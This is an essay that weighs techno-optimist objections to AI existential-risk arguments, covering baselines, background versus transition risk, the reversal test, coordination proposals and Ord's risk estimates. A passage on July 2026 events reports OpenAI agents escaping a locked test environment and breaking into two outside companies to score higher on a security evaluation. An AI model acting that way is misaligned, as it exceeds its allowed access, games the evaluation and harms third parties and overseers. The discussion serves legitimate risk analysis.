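# Is There a Safe Baseline? Techno-Optimist Objections to AI Existential-Risk Arguments, and the Replies

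## The AI risk argument and the idea of a baseline

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of some other permanent loss of most of humanity's future prospects. A number of researchers and writers, here called the risk community, believe that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) carries a serious risk of this kind. Their critics include many techno-optimists, who expect technology to bring more good than harm. One of the techno-optimists' complaints is that people who fear AI compare a world that has it with a calm, stable world that has never existed. Whether this complaint is fair depends on what the risk argument claims and which worlds should be compared.

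### The argument in two premises

*AI Survival Stories*, by the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, gives a compact version of the argument with two premises. The first is that AI systems will become extremely powerful, and the second is that if they do, they will destroy humanity. A system counts as "extremely powerful" if it has the capabilities needed to threaten humanity's survival. "Destroy" covers not only extinction but also a drastic fall in population that lasts for thousands of years, or a loss of autonomy so deep that people can no longer make meaningful choices. It does not cover a world where AI systems hold political power but leave people a good deal of freedom in their private lives. The argument concerns a period of a few thousand years.

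Anyone who expects humanity to survive has to reject one of the premises, and Cappelen and colleagues sort the ways to do this into four "survival stories". In two of them, the first premise is false, either because scientific barriers keep AI systems from becoming so powerful or because humanity bans the research and keeps the ban in force. The premise therefore holds only if such systems are feasible and every ban eventually fails. Millions of systems in charge of much of the economy and of weapons might be dangerous because of their number, even if each were only at roughly human level, and a terrorist group might use a powerful system to do things the system would never do by itself. Cappelen and colleagues cite the steady returns that developers have had from more computing power as evidence that such systems are feasible. As a reason to expect bans to fail, they cite a race in which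 each developer collects the rewards while the whole world carries the risk.

The second premise fails if powerful AI systems have no goal that the destruction of humanity would serve. Cappelen and colleagues call this alignment, and even a system that cared only about mathematics and left people alone would qualify. They doubt that even this minimal alignment is likely, because almost any goal takes scarce resources, people will try to control AI systems, and power is useful for nearly every purpose (instrumental convergence). The premise also fails if oversight works, meaning that people can reliably detect and disable the systems that do have such a goal. The worry here is that every safeguard depends on something fallible, such as a human operator or an off switch, and small chances of failure add up over thousands of years.

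Even defenders of the second premise disagree about how strongly it supports the argument. In reply to the point that a state can seek power without destroying its rivals, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne concede that the exact force of instrumental convergence is still under investigation. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, divides the case differently, into three claims: superhuman systems will probably pursue goals, those goals will probably be about as bad for people as an empty universe, and systems with such goals would be able to take control of the future. She finds gaps in this case. A system could keep a house tidy or make a shop profitable without any drive to reshape the universe for that purpose, and an AI whose values differ a little from one's own may be no worse than a human stranger with similarly different values. Grace does not claim that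 these gaps defeat the argument, and she allows that somebody may be able to fill them or already has.

So the argument yields a probability, not a proof. Cappelen and colleagues treat the four survival stories as layers of protection, ask how likely each is to fail if the ones before it have failed, and multiply those probabilities. If every layer has a 50% chance of holding, the chance of destruction is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 6.25%. If every layer has a 10% chance of holding, the result is about 66%, and if every layer has a 90% chance, it is 0.01%. The inputs are judgments, and differences that seem modest at each layer lead to very different estimates of the overall risk.

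The calculation doesn't estimate what happens to humanity if nobody builds such systems. A world that bans the research counts as surviving because AI does not destroy it, even though nuclear war or a pandemic still might. This omission doesn't affect an estimate of the danger from AI, but deciding whether or when to build it also requires knowing how people would fare without it, which is the question techno-optimists raise.

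### Who the techno-optimists are

The philosopher John Danaher, in *Techno-Optimism*, describes techno-optimism as a stance, a commitment that someone keeps up over time. Techno-optimists believe that good outweighs bad in the world, or one day will, and that technology does much to bring this about. The stance can be bold or cautious, and Danaher sets out three grades of it:

| Form | How far the good prevails | How sure this is | What technology contributes |
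|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | By a long distance | Certain | It is necessary and sufficient |
| Moderate | By a moderate distance | More probable than not | It is important |
| Weak | By a marginal distance | Possible | It is important but not decisive |

The rows are only illustrations, and people mix entries from different rows. Danaher holds that a defence of any mixture needs four premises: a facts premise about how the world is or will be, a value premise that gives the criteria for good and bad, an evaluation premise that the good prevails by those criteria, and a technology premise that technology plays a key part in making it prevail. His model case for the present is Steven Pinker's *Enlightenment Now*. Pinker takes criteria such as life expectancy, child mortality and poverty, and argues that each has improved over the past 250 to 300 years. Danaher concludes that the strong forms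 are indefensible, but that a modest form relying on human effort and good institutions may survive criticism.

Danaher uses "technology" to mean everything a society's technological production turns out, so a person can be a techno-optimist and still fear one particular machine. He also declines to define optimism as the belief that things are better than they would otherwise have been, because the verdict would then depend on the comparison chosen. The complaint about the AI risk argument is a claim about a comparison of this kind. General confidence in technology does not establish that claim, so a techno-optimist who makes it needs separate evidence.

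In arguments about AI, "techno-optimist" usually refers to a narrower group, people whose confidence in technology makes them doubt the case for slowing AI down. *The Stories We Govern By*, by Oldenburg and Papyshev, maps three camps: existential-risk proponents, accelerationists (who want AI to advance faster), and critical AI scholars (who focus on the present). Techno-optimists in the narrower sense differ widely about how dangerous AI is. The investor Marc Andreessen is near one end. According to a hostile summary in OnlySky's *The blind, dangerous enthusiasm of a 'Techno-Optimist'*, his manifesto treats technology as purely good and says nobody should regulate it or hold it back. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, an essay from the AI company Mechanize, appeals to experience, arguing that people keep giving AI systems new powers and rarely if ever catch one plotting to kill everyone. That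 is evidence about existing systems, but the second premise concerns much more powerful ones. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* fits the label loosely at best, since it rejects both utopian and dystopian pictures, but it too presents AI as a tool that people can keep under control without drastic policy.

Others accept that AI is dangerous but still favour speed. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) is a standard source for the risk argument, considers when to launch AI far beyond human ability. He approaches the question from a person-affecting view, which counts only benefits and harms to people who exist or will exist whatever we choose. On that view, he finds that even high probabilities of catastrophe are often worth accepting, because without such AI those people will die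 of age and disease. But the best timing, all things considered, depends on important factors that the paper leaves out, according to a note at the top of the online version. Despite this caveat, Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, reads Bostrom as mostly in favour of rushing and calls the accelerationist position abhorrent in present circumstances.

Adam Kaufman, commenting on the forum essay *Winning the power to lose*, attributes the difference to values. Some people, he says, would happily take a 50% chance of death for a 50% chance of a superintelligence that shares human aims, while others would refuse far better odds. Another commenter replies that people who favour speed still tend to think the risk is low. Neither commenter offers data. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating*, a reply to people who give great weight to the far future, takes a more radical position.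 It argues that even if AI destroyed humanity, the result would not resemble an asteroid strike, because the AI systems would presumably go on to build their own civilisation. Whether that would be a consolation is a question of values that facts about AI cannot settle.

### Baseline, hazard rate, background risk, transition risk

Economists who assess regulations routinely compare courses of events. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA 2017) defines a baseline as the best assessment of the world without the proposed action. The Mercatus Center, a research centre that has graded such assessments, adds that the description must cover the world "not just now but in the future". Government agencies often get this wrong. For 2008 to 2010, the centre gave them an average of 2.4 points out of 5 for their baselines, and it found that 15 of 72 rules had a baseline that rested on no analysis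 or evidence.

The baseline is what would happen without the action under discussion. For a regulator considering a ban on advanced AI, the baseline is that companies keep building it. In the dispute about existential risk, the risky choice is building advanced AI, so the baseline is what would happen without it, or if it came later. Switching which option is called the baseline doesn't change the difference between them, but it may change which one people feel they have to justify.

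A medical decision can illustrate the remaining terms, and Bostrom uses a heart patient for the same purpose. Suppose a scan finds a bulge in the wall of a woman's artery. If she leaves it alone, then each year she is still alive, there is a 2% chance that it bursts and kills her. That figure is a hazard rate, the chance per year that a harm occurs if it has not occurred yet. A surgeon can remove the bulge permanently, but 5% of patients die in the operation. Her baseline is life with the bulge. She would prefer to have neither the bulge nor the surgery, but that is not an option.

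The 2% a year is her background risk, which accumulates for as long as she stays in her present condition. Her chance of surviving it for *n* years is 0.98 to the power *n*, so after ten years it is about 82%. The 5% is a transition risk, which she runs once, when she passes from one condition to the other. She can't decide just by picking the smaller percentage, because only the 2% is a yearly rate. Her background risk adds up to just under 4% over two years and nearly 6% over three. Waiting may still be the better choice if surgeons are improving fast enough that the fall in the 5% outweighs the risk she runs in the meantime.

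For humanity, background risk is the danger that builds up each year from causes other than advanced AI, and transition risk is the one-off chance of catastrophe when people first build and deploy it. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI with the breadth of human ability) credits the distinction to Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and the word "transition" to Toby Ord's *The Precipice*. It calls background risk "state risk". The woman's doctors would take their percentages from the records of earlier patients, but nobody has such records for the arrival of advanced AI.

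The economists Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) express the same idea in continuous time in *Existential Risk and Growth*. If *X* is the hazard rate added up over the whole future, the probability of never suffering the catastrophe is e^(−*X*). A hazard rate that stays above some fixed positive level, however low, makes *X* infinite and the probability zero, so long-run survival requires the hazard rate to fall towards zero. Cappelen and colleagues use this kind of accumulation to argue against oversight, but the same reasoning applies equally to a world that has no advanced AI but keeps its other dangers.

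### Two objections in one image

Critics sometimes accuse the risk community of imagining AI's dangers in a pristine state of nature. This charge combines two objections that need different evidence.

One objection is about the baseline: the world without advanced AI is itself dangerous, and it is changing. *Safe Stasis Fallacy*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, borrows Lewis Anslow's idea that it is a fallacy to treat technological stagnation as safer than acceleration. Society keeps changing even when a technology is held back. Opponents of nuclear power did not campaign for coal, but the pressure for economic growth continued, and where they delayed reactors, the result was more coal. A person can accept both premises of the risk argument and still raise this objection, because it only blocks the inference from "AI is dangerous" to "we are safer without it". It does not establish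 that we are safer with AI. *Safe Stasis Fallacy* presents the choice as a trade-off between risks, and leaves open whether to speed up, to develop protective technologies first, or to stop.

The other objection is that an AI catastrophe scenario may place a very capable system in a world with today's computer security, medicine and other AI systems, where nothing can stop it. The critic replies that defences will also have improved by the time such a system exists, partly with the help of earlier AI. This challenges the second premise, particularly the case against oversight. If the objection succeeds, the transition risk is lower than the scenario implies, however safe the baseline is.

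Not everyone in the risk community assumes a static world in this way. Cappelen and colleagues consider the hope that AI will make AI safer. They reply that danger and protection will advance at uneven rates, so over a long enough time the periods when danger is ahead could be enough to destroy us. Uneven rates are also a problem for optimists. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simplest model, faster technological progress never raises the total risk, but this holds only if everything that affects the hazard speeds up together. They give a counterexample in which protective measures improve on a fixed timetable while a dangerous technology grows. If the technology alone speeds up enough, the chance of long-run survival drops from above zero to zero.

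Either objection can hold when the other fails. Suppose the woman with the bulge can reach only a field hospital with no blood bank or intensive care, and her surgeon's estimate allows for this. The first objection holds because doing nothing is not safe for her, but the second fails because the estimate describes her operation correctly. Only the second objection holds for a healthy man who wants a cosmetic operation and is told a death rate from before antibiotics. He can safely do nothing, but the estimate leaves out everything medicine has learned since. A sudden leap in AI in a world already at risk of nuclear war would resemble the woman's case, while slow progress in AI in a world with no other serious dangers would resemble the man's.

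## Is there a safe status quo to keep?

### Cowen and the end of the calm

The economist Tyler Cowen made the objection about the baseline in a March 2023 Marginal Revolution post, *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history*. He begins by saying that most living Americans grew up in a world where the United States dominated much of the globe, which kept them fairly safe, and where technology did not change radically. Except for those who remember the Second World War or had to fight in Korea or Vietnam, he writes, Americans have lived in a bubble "outside of history".

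Cowen thinks the bubble is about to burst. He sees AI as a transformational technology, and biomedicine as possibly another, so he believes the years without radical change are over. American dominance may last longer, but it is under strain, and in 2023 he thought its future depended on Ukraine and Taiwan. Because he expects the calm to end regardless, he says there is no "ongoing stasis" option. The remaining options are upheaval with advanced AI or upheaval without it, and he asks whether people will at least get something in return.

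With AI, Cowen believes they will. Cheap intelligence would bring immense benefits, could help against other existential risks, and might prolong American dominance, since Americans lead the field. If Americans wait, he expects them to face a "more Chinese" version of the alignment problem. He also rules out international cooperation, because governments could not revive the World Trade Organization, make the United Nations work or stop the war in Ukraine. He compares AI to the printing press, which he partly blames for the religious wars of the seventeenth century, though he thinks anyone replaying history would still accept it. He concludes that "we should take the plunge".

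He acknowledges that the calm in his first premise is American. If anything, that helps his case, because a peace that much of the world never had is a poor baseline for humanity. The problem is his claim that the calm is ending anyway. Of the two features he names, the one he is sure will end is the absence of radical technological change, mainly because of AI. But people deciding whether to build advanced AI can't assume that the upheaval it would cause will happen whatever they decide. They can treat war over Taiwan or new biotechnology as independent of that decision, but then they need evidence of how large those background risks are.

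For a single country or company, the reasoning is less circular. If China will build advanced AI whatever Americans do, then Cowen is right to include the upheaval from AI in the American baseline. So his argument depends heavily on the premise that nobody can arrange for everyone to slow down together, and he gives that premise only a few lines.

Even if the calm is over, that doesn't mean this technology must come at this speed. Cowen's argument rules out a world that stays as it is, but it doesn't rank the remaining choices, which include advanced AI soon, advanced AI in ten years after more safety research, and no advanced AI at all. To favor AI soon, he would have to show that it would do more good than harm in a world already in turmoil, and that waiting would not do better. He says the good will considerably outweigh the bad, but in the same post he recommends agnosticism about the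 long-run effects of radical technologies, which makes it hard for him to be confident about the benefits.

### When stopping one technology leaves a worse one

*Safe Stasis Fallacy* reaches a more modest conclusion from similar premises. The name comes from the writer Louis Anslow (spelled "Lewis" in the post), who curates Pessimists Archive, a collection on past fears of technology. In his example, campaigns against nuclear power led to more coal use, but only because people still wanted electricity and coal was the substitute. If demand had fallen or the substitute had been cleaner than a reactor, the campaigns would have done less damage or none.

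So anyone who applies the example to AI has to say what corresponds to the coal. *Safe Stasis Fallacy* suggests existing AI systems. If progress stopped today, people would still use these systems to spread disinformation, and companies would keep finding new jobs to automate with them. Workers would lose some of the same jobs, but without the productivity gains that could have paid for a basic income. In Cowen's argument, the coal is Chinese AI. The two cases call for different remedies, since better rules for existing systems might deal with disinformation but would do nothing about a foreign competitor.

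A commenter on the post objects that nuclear power was meant to replace a harmful source of energy, whereas AI that makes pictures does not replace harmful artists. On this view, people commit the fallacy only when they block something that would have replaced something worse. That seems too narrow, because a new technology can also protect against dangers it does not replace, as a vaccine does. But the commenter is right that the nuclear example is persuasive in large part because the harms of the alternative are well known, while the harms of halting AI are less definite.

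Another commenter, who has worked on regulation in both industries, draws the opposite lesson from the same history, arguing that nuclear energy is safe partly because campaigners made governments regulate it heavily. On this view, public fear made nuclear power safer as well as increasing the use of coal. The commenter's only evidence is personal experience, but pressure to slow down AI could also lead companies to build it more carefully.

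The same commenter compares arguing over whether to speed up or slow down to arguing over whether to stop the tides, which come in regardless. A good reply in the comment section of *Safe Stasis Fallacy* is that public pressure does seem to have stopped the advance of nuclear power. This example weakens part of Cowen's case, because opponents of a technology can only do damage by holding it back if they are able to hold it back. A techno-optimist can still say that stopping AI is impossible, or that it is possible and would be harmful, but the nuclear example supports only the second claim.

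The post doesn't argue for faster or slower progress. In a discussion of it on the forum LessWrong, a commenter under *Safe Stasis Fallacy* agrees that stasis isn't safe by default, but adds that progress without direction doesn't solve the problem either.

### Does delay cost lives?

In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, Andreessen (2023) argues that a world without progress would get steadily worse. He says growth can come only from more people, more natural resources or better technology. Since populations in rich countries are shrinking and resources are limited, he concludes that only technology can keep growth going. He expects a world without growth to bring fighting over what there is, then collapse and eventually death. He also argues that AI can prevent deaths from car crashes, pandemics and wartime friendly fire, so "any deceleration of AI will cost lives". He calls deaths that AI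 would have prevented "a form of murder". On January 1, 2026, his firm re-released a recorded discussion of the manifesto by Horowitz and Andreessen (2023).

The manifesto contains some evidence against its own premise about stagnation. It opens with a passage by the writer Marian Tupy, who points out that people were foragers for 290,000 of our species' 300,000 years, and that a Sumerian from 4000 BC would have found Norman England quite familiar. Life was poor throughout, but humanity did not die out for lack of growth. A defender of Andreessen could answer, perhaps rightly, that foragers had no nuclear weapons or pension systems, and that a modern society might cope much worse with stagnation. But slowing AI would not end technological progress. Engineers would still improve batteries and vaccines, and Andreessen himself expects a great deal from nuclear power.

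The claim about lives is stronger. If AI will speed up the discovery of cures, delaying it means some patients will die who would otherwise have lived. Fortune (2023) answered the manifesto by questioning whether anybody seriously wants to slow AI in science and medicine. This reply works only to the extent that medicine can do without the most advanced general systems. A ban on larger general models would not affect a program that reads X-rays, but it could delay a general system able to plan biology experiments.

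Fortune also brings up the lives that AI could end, which Andreessen's claim leaves out. A drug agency that requires trials lets some patients die waiting for a good drug but saves others from a bad one, so counting only the first group can't show whether trials cause more deaths than they prevent. The word "any" makes Andreessen's claim very hard to defend, since a single delay that prevented a large accident would be an exception. To claim instead that most delays would cause more deaths than they prevented, he would need an estimate of the danger, and the manifesto has none. Bostrom's paper on timing includes both the deaths from delay and the deaths AI could cause in one calculation.

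Whether the deaths can be called murder depends on the baseline. Andreessen treats the patients whom AI would have cured as already saved, so whoever slows AI takes their lives. Someone who takes the present world as the baseline would say that these patients are dying of disease and that AI might rescue them. The number of deaths is the same under both descriptions. Psychologists have found that such differences in description can change people's choices, which supports a more careful version of the techno-optimist charge.

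### The reversal test

In one experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, a disease threatens to kill 600 people. One programme saves 200 of them for certain, and another has a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. When the experimenters described the results as lives saved, 72% of people preferred the certain programme, compared with 22% when they described the same results as deaths.

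Bostrom and Ord cite this experiment in *The Reversal Test* (2006), a paper on status quo bias, which they define as an irrational preference for an option because it keeps things as they are. They also cite a study of two groups of California electricity customers, one with a much more reliable supply than the other. Researchers offered both groups the same six combinations of reliability and price. In the group with the more reliable supply, 60.2% chose to keep it, and only 5.7% chose the other group's cheaper, less reliable supply. In the other group, 58.3% chose to keep what they had, and only 5.8% chose the more reliable supply at the higher price.

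Status quo bias is hard to prove in a single argument, because a person may have good reasons for preferring the present. Bostrom and Ord propose a test for it. Someone who thinks it would be bad either to raise or to lower some quantity, such as human intelligence, believes that its present value is better than anything a little above or below it. Most values of most quantities are not like that, so the person needs to explain why this one is. Without an explanation, there is reason to suspect bias. Bostrom and Ord use the test to defend the genetic enhancement of human intelligence, and they add that in many cases people can give the explanation it requires.

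Here the quantity is the ability of the most capable AI systems. Someone who likes today's systems and wants progress to stop with them needs to explain why the present level is best, because it would be a strange coincidence if AI had reached its ideal level this year. Someone who would gladly go back to the systems of 2020 doesn't have to explain this, since they don't think the present level is best.

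The best explanation is probably that the danger comes all at once. Suppose that each improvement in AI is useful, up to some unknown level at which systems become able to destroy humanity. Someone at an ordinary point below that level can think slightly better AI would be good in itself and still refuse the next step, because it might reach that level. If the step brings a gain of 1 when it goes well and a loss of 199 when it reaches that level, it breaks even at a 0.5% chance of disaster, because 0.995 × 1 equals 0.005 × 199. At any higher chance, the expected loss is greater than the expected gain. These numbers are invented, but the example shows that a person can have reason to stop at the present level even if nothing about it is special.

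Bostrom and Ord discuss an argument of this kind and warn that uncertainty alone doesn't favour the status quo, since a change may also turn out better than expected. They imagine a tribe of early hominids deciding whether to acquire modern human intelligence. The tribe could not have foreseen literature or science, so it would have undervalued the change. The story is less reassuring when applied to AI, because the tribe itself would have become more intelligent, whereas the risk community fears a separate, more intelligent population that may not care about humans.

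Another answer is that moving to a better state can be too expensive or too dangerous. The United States might do well to keep its old units of measurement even if metric units are better, because switching is expensive. Similarly, a person could think that a world with very capable and friendly AI would be much better than ours, and still object to the risk of getting there. For cognitive enhancement, Bostrom and Ord reply that people bear the burden of the transition once but keep the benefits permanently. That reply fails if the transition may cause extinction, because extinction would leave nobody to enjoy the benefits. They also concede that the test gives a less definite verdict when the proposed change is very large, and a jump from present systems to superintelligence would be among the largest changes possible.

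In Bostrom and Ord's second version of the test, poisoned water slightly damages everyone's brain, and doctors compensate with a permanent gene therapy. Years later the poison begins to disappear, so people are about to become more intelligent than they were at the start. Adding new poison to prevent this would be absurd, so Bostrom and Ord conclude that enhancement would have been good in the first place. In a similar story about AI, a fault slows the world's computer chips, engineers write better software to compensate, and then the fault disappears, so AI systems are about to become far more capable than before. Leaving some of the chips switched off would not be absurd. Someone who fears powerful AI will want to do exactly that, and not because the chips were slower last year. So a person can pass the second test too and still oppose more powerful AI.

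It is also unclear what the status quo is, because companies keep improving AI unless someone interferes. If the status quo is the present pace, the test applies to people who think that both a faster and a slower pace would be worse. Andreessen, who wants to go faster, passes easily, and so do people who want to go slower. A government official who says that companies are moving at about the right speed would have to explain why either change would be worse.

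### What people who want to slow AI propose

The risk community's proposals vary widely, and the charge that they rely on a safe, stable world best fits those that would halt AI development the longest. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two of the community's most pessimistic members, want a worldwide ban on developing advanced AI, with no end date. People living under such a ban would face the background risk from other dangers for as long as it lasted. If those dangers never declined, a permanent ban would only change what eventually destroys humanity.

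Yudkowsky and Soares believe that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like present methods, everyone will die. Someone who believes that can fully accept the dangers of a world without AI and still prefer that world, as long as those dangers are less deadly than AI or at least slower. Their disagreement with Cowen is mostly about how dangerous AI is.

A permanent ban would also change society. Computing power gets cheaper and programmers find methods that need less of it, so inspectors would have to watch smaller and smaller machines. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Safe Stasis Fallacy* predicts that blocking a friendly superintelligence would leave people with more tyranny from human governments. The reply is that nobody has such a system ready to govern, and that governments work badly mainly because citizens want conflicting things, which more intelligence would not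 fix. Still, a ban that lasted for generations would need new surveillance powers, and its supporters have to count the danger of those powers among its risks.

In *We're Arguing About AI Safety Wrong*, Toner (2025) recommends discussing criticism of that kind in terms of dynamism and stasis, a contrast she takes from Virginia Postrel's 1998 book *The Future and Its Enemies*. Postrel contrasts a world of open-ended discovery and competition with one that planners try to keep under control. Someone who objects to stasis in this sense may think that central control is harmful even where it prevents accidents. That objection to a ban would still apply if the world without AI were perfectly safe.

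The *Statement on Superintelligence*, organised by the Future of Life Institute, calls for a prohibition until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can proceed safely and strong public support, as Turning Point USA reported the wording. The Center for AI Safety later counted more than 50,000 signatures. It is hard to know in advance how much this proposal depends on the baseline. If researchers reached a consensus after ten years, people would have accepted ten years of background risk in exchange for a safer transition. If researchers never agreed, the prohibition would become a permanent ban, with all its problems.

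In a July 2026 letter called "Pacing the Frontier", employees of the AI companies made a much milder request. They asked the US government to back international work on technology and rules that would let people control the speed of automated AI development. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that senior executives were among the signers, and Willison (2026) put the total number of signers at 1,324 a few days later. The Decoder pointed out that the letter does not call for a stop or a pause, and that its signers disagree with one another.

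This request does not depend on a stable world. The signers want to be able to gain time because they expect rapid change. They think that companies may be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then become too fast for anyone to understand or control the results. A techno-optimist who agreed with Cowen that the stable period is over could sign the letter without contradiction, but might still object that governments would misuse the tools or use them too readily.

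Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that it may be necessary to pace AI development so that society has time to "harden" around new capabilities, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). This reason for slowing down assumes that society will change in the meantime. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, raises a related worry in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He compares political institutions to Treebeard, the slow-speaking tree in *The Lord of the Rings*, and notes that in only four years AI models went from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. If institutions are as slow as he suggests, a delay gives them a chance to catch up.

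A delay of a year or two helps only if companies repair their software and governments write rules faster than the danger grows. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's counterexample, slowing a dangerous technology helps because protective measures improve on a fixed timetable. But if the best protection comes from more capable AI, a slowdown delays it too, and society gains less from the extra time than Altman hopes. The two sides disagree about where safety comes from, and neither has to believe that the status quo is safe.

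### Can anyone slow down?

Cowen's premise that cooperation is not an option was reasonable in 2023, but his examples support it less than he suggests. He cites the World Trade Organization and the United Nations, which need agreement among many governments on many subjects. A deal on AI could begin with the few countries and companies that build the most capable systems. In 1963, during the Cold War, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. However, they could detect one another's tests from a distance, and a training run inside a data centre is much easier to hide.

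The events of July 2026 give some evidence on whether companies will stop at all. OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a locked testing environment and broken into at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, while trying to score higher on a security evaluation. Axios reported that Altman said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause its model training. So a leading company can stop despite competition, even one whose head had been a prominent supporter of acceleration. But OpenAI stopped after its own systems had done damage, which is a much stronger motive than a warning about the future, and one company pausing is different from several companies cooperating.

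The prisoner's dilemma in the title of the Axios article explains why the difference matters. In a simple version, two companies each get 3 points if both slow down and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 1. Each company gains one point by racing, whatever its rival does, so both race and end up with 2 instead of 3. A penalty of more than one point for racing would make slowing down the better choice for each company, whatever the other does. But somebody would have to detect the racing and impose the penalty on foreign companies as well as domestic ones.

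The open letter "Pacing the Frontier" is about roughly this problem. The signers say that every company and every country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the tools for slowing down together do not yet exist. They agree with Cowen about the situation but don't think it has to last. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Zvi Mowshowitz supports the letter, which he reads as a request to prepare for future coordination without changing pace now. The letter shows that many people inside the competing companies want to cooperate. They turned to a government because they can't bring it about themselves.

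Amodei accepts Cowen's premise but has still tried to change the situation it describes. In January 2026, Semafor reported, he argued that democracies must move fast enough to stay ahead of autocracies but carefully enough to avoid catastrophe. Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, read him as saying flatly that others would go ahead regardless, and criticised him for it. Six months later Amodei signed the request for an international effort. These positions are consistent, because a company that would lose by slowing down alone may gain a great deal from an agreement that also binds its rivals.

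Others have tried to start before any agreement exists. The Arms Control Association's *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* (2026) describes an April 2026 meeting at Asilomar, California, that was part of an effort to bring AI laboratories together with governments and weapons experts. The organisers chose Asilomar because scientists had met there in 1975 to discuss the risks of recombinant DNA, after a voluntary halt to some experiments. Biologists then resumed the work under safety guidelines, so a pause does not always turn into a ban. But they were a small community without hundreds of billions of dollars at stake.

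The Arms Control Association article also gives a reason not to wait for proof that cooperation will work. Restraint becomes much harder once military planners have built a new AI capability into nuclear forces, or laboratories have built it into biological work. If that is right, Cowen's premise is partly self-fulfilling. Governments that assume nobody will cooperate have little reason to fund ways to check on one another, and without them, each has good reason to keep racing.

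## How dangerous is the world without advanced AI?

Even if governments managed to hold back advanced AI, people would still face volcanoes, epidemics and nuclear weapons. How much this helps the techno-optimist's case depends on how large these dangers are, because a world without advanced AI could be unsafe and still be much safer than a world with it. Researchers have a good method for estimating an upper limit on the natural dangers, but they mostly have to rely on judgment for the man-made ones, which are probably far larger.

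### What humanity's long survival shows

Humans have never gone extinct, so the rate of human extinction can't be estimated by counting past cases. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) instead starts from how long *Homo sapiens* has survived. Its most cautious estimate uses fossils from Ethiopia that are about 195,000 years old. If natural disasters have a constant chance *μ* of wiping out humanity each year, the probability of surviving for *t* years is e^(−*μt*). A high *μ* would make surviving for 200,000 years extremely unlikely, and the less likely a rate makes that survival, the less plausible the rate is.

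If the extinction rate were 1 in 14,000 a year, humanity's chance of lasting 200,000 years would be about one in a million, so Snyder-Beattie and colleagues treat any higher rate as practically ruled out. At 1 in 87,000 the chance is about one in ten, so rates between the two are unlikely but possible. Counting from the origin of the genus *Homo*, two million years ago, lowers the one-in-ten limit to 1 in 870,000. These figures are upper limits, and the true rate could be much lower.

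Only species that survive can do this calculation, which could bias the result. If science takes a long time to invent, every species that dates its own fossils will find a long record, however dangerous its planet is. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues answer this objection with an example. If the yearly extinction risk were 1 in 1,000 and science typically took a million years to develop, almost every species would die out first. The few that invented science would have done so unusually early, after about 1,000 years. Their records would be short, so our long record is evidence against a risk that high. In the simplest model, correcting for survivorship changes the limits by less than a factor of two.

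The answer fails if science takes an almost fixed time to develop, close to 200,000 years, so nobody could have developed it early. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find this implausible, partly because some people in Africa made art and advanced tools about 164,000 years ago, long before such behaviour spread through Europe. They also compare their limits with evidence that depends little on human survival. Fossils suggest a mass extinction about once every 30 million years, and the usual estimates of extinction rates for mammal species are also below the most cautious limit.

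None of this covers dangers that our ancestors didn't face. We have no record of surviving advanced AI, and only about 80 years of surviving nuclear weapons. The same formula applied to 80 years gives a one-in-ten limit of roughly 3% a year and a one-in-a-million limit of about 17% a year. Hardly anyone believes the risk of extinction from nuclear war is that high, so we learn almost nothing from the record. The answer to the survivorship worry doesn't help either, since the lucky survivors of a very dangerous period would also have a short record.

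Snyder-Beattie and colleagues therefore turn to rougher evidence. John F. Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis at between one in three and even. Even if only one nuclear war in a thousand would kill everyone, the risk of extinction in 1962 was more than four times their most cautious limit for all natural causes combined. Kennedy's odds were a guess and the one-in-a-thousand figure is an assumption, but the comparison suggests why most researchers expect most of the background risk to come from human inventions.

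### Ord's estimates

In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord, one of the three, had to guess how large the man-made dangers are. His table, reproduced in the forum post *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, gives his estimate of the chance that each cause will bring about an existential catastrophe within a hundred years. "Unaligned AI" means AI whose goals conflict with people's goals.

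| Cause | Chance within 100 years |
|---|---|
| Asteroids, volcanoes and exploding stars | 1 in 10,000 |
| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 |
| Other man-made dangers he could name | 1 in 50 |
| Man-made dangers nobody has foreseen | 1 in 30 |
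| All causes | 1 in 6 |

Subtracting Ord's 1 in 10 for AI from his total of 1 in 6 leaves 1 in 15, or about 7% a century, for everything else. (Adding up the other rows gives nearer 9%, because Ord rounds heavily.) A constant yearly risk *h* that adds up to 7% over a century satisfies (1 − *h*)^100 = 0.93, which makes *h* about 0.07%, or 1 in 1,400. That is ten times the most cautious upper limit on the yearly risk of natural extinction. Ord also counts permanent collapse or tyranny as a catastrophe, so the two figures don't measure exactly the same thing, but the comparison still gives an idea of how much of his non-AI risk comes from people.

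Ord counts the other dangers, considers them serious, and ranks AI above every one of them, so it's unfair to say that he compares AI with a calm and stable world. A techno-optimist can still reject the ranking, but that disagreement is about how dangerous AI is, not whether Ord accounted for other dangers.

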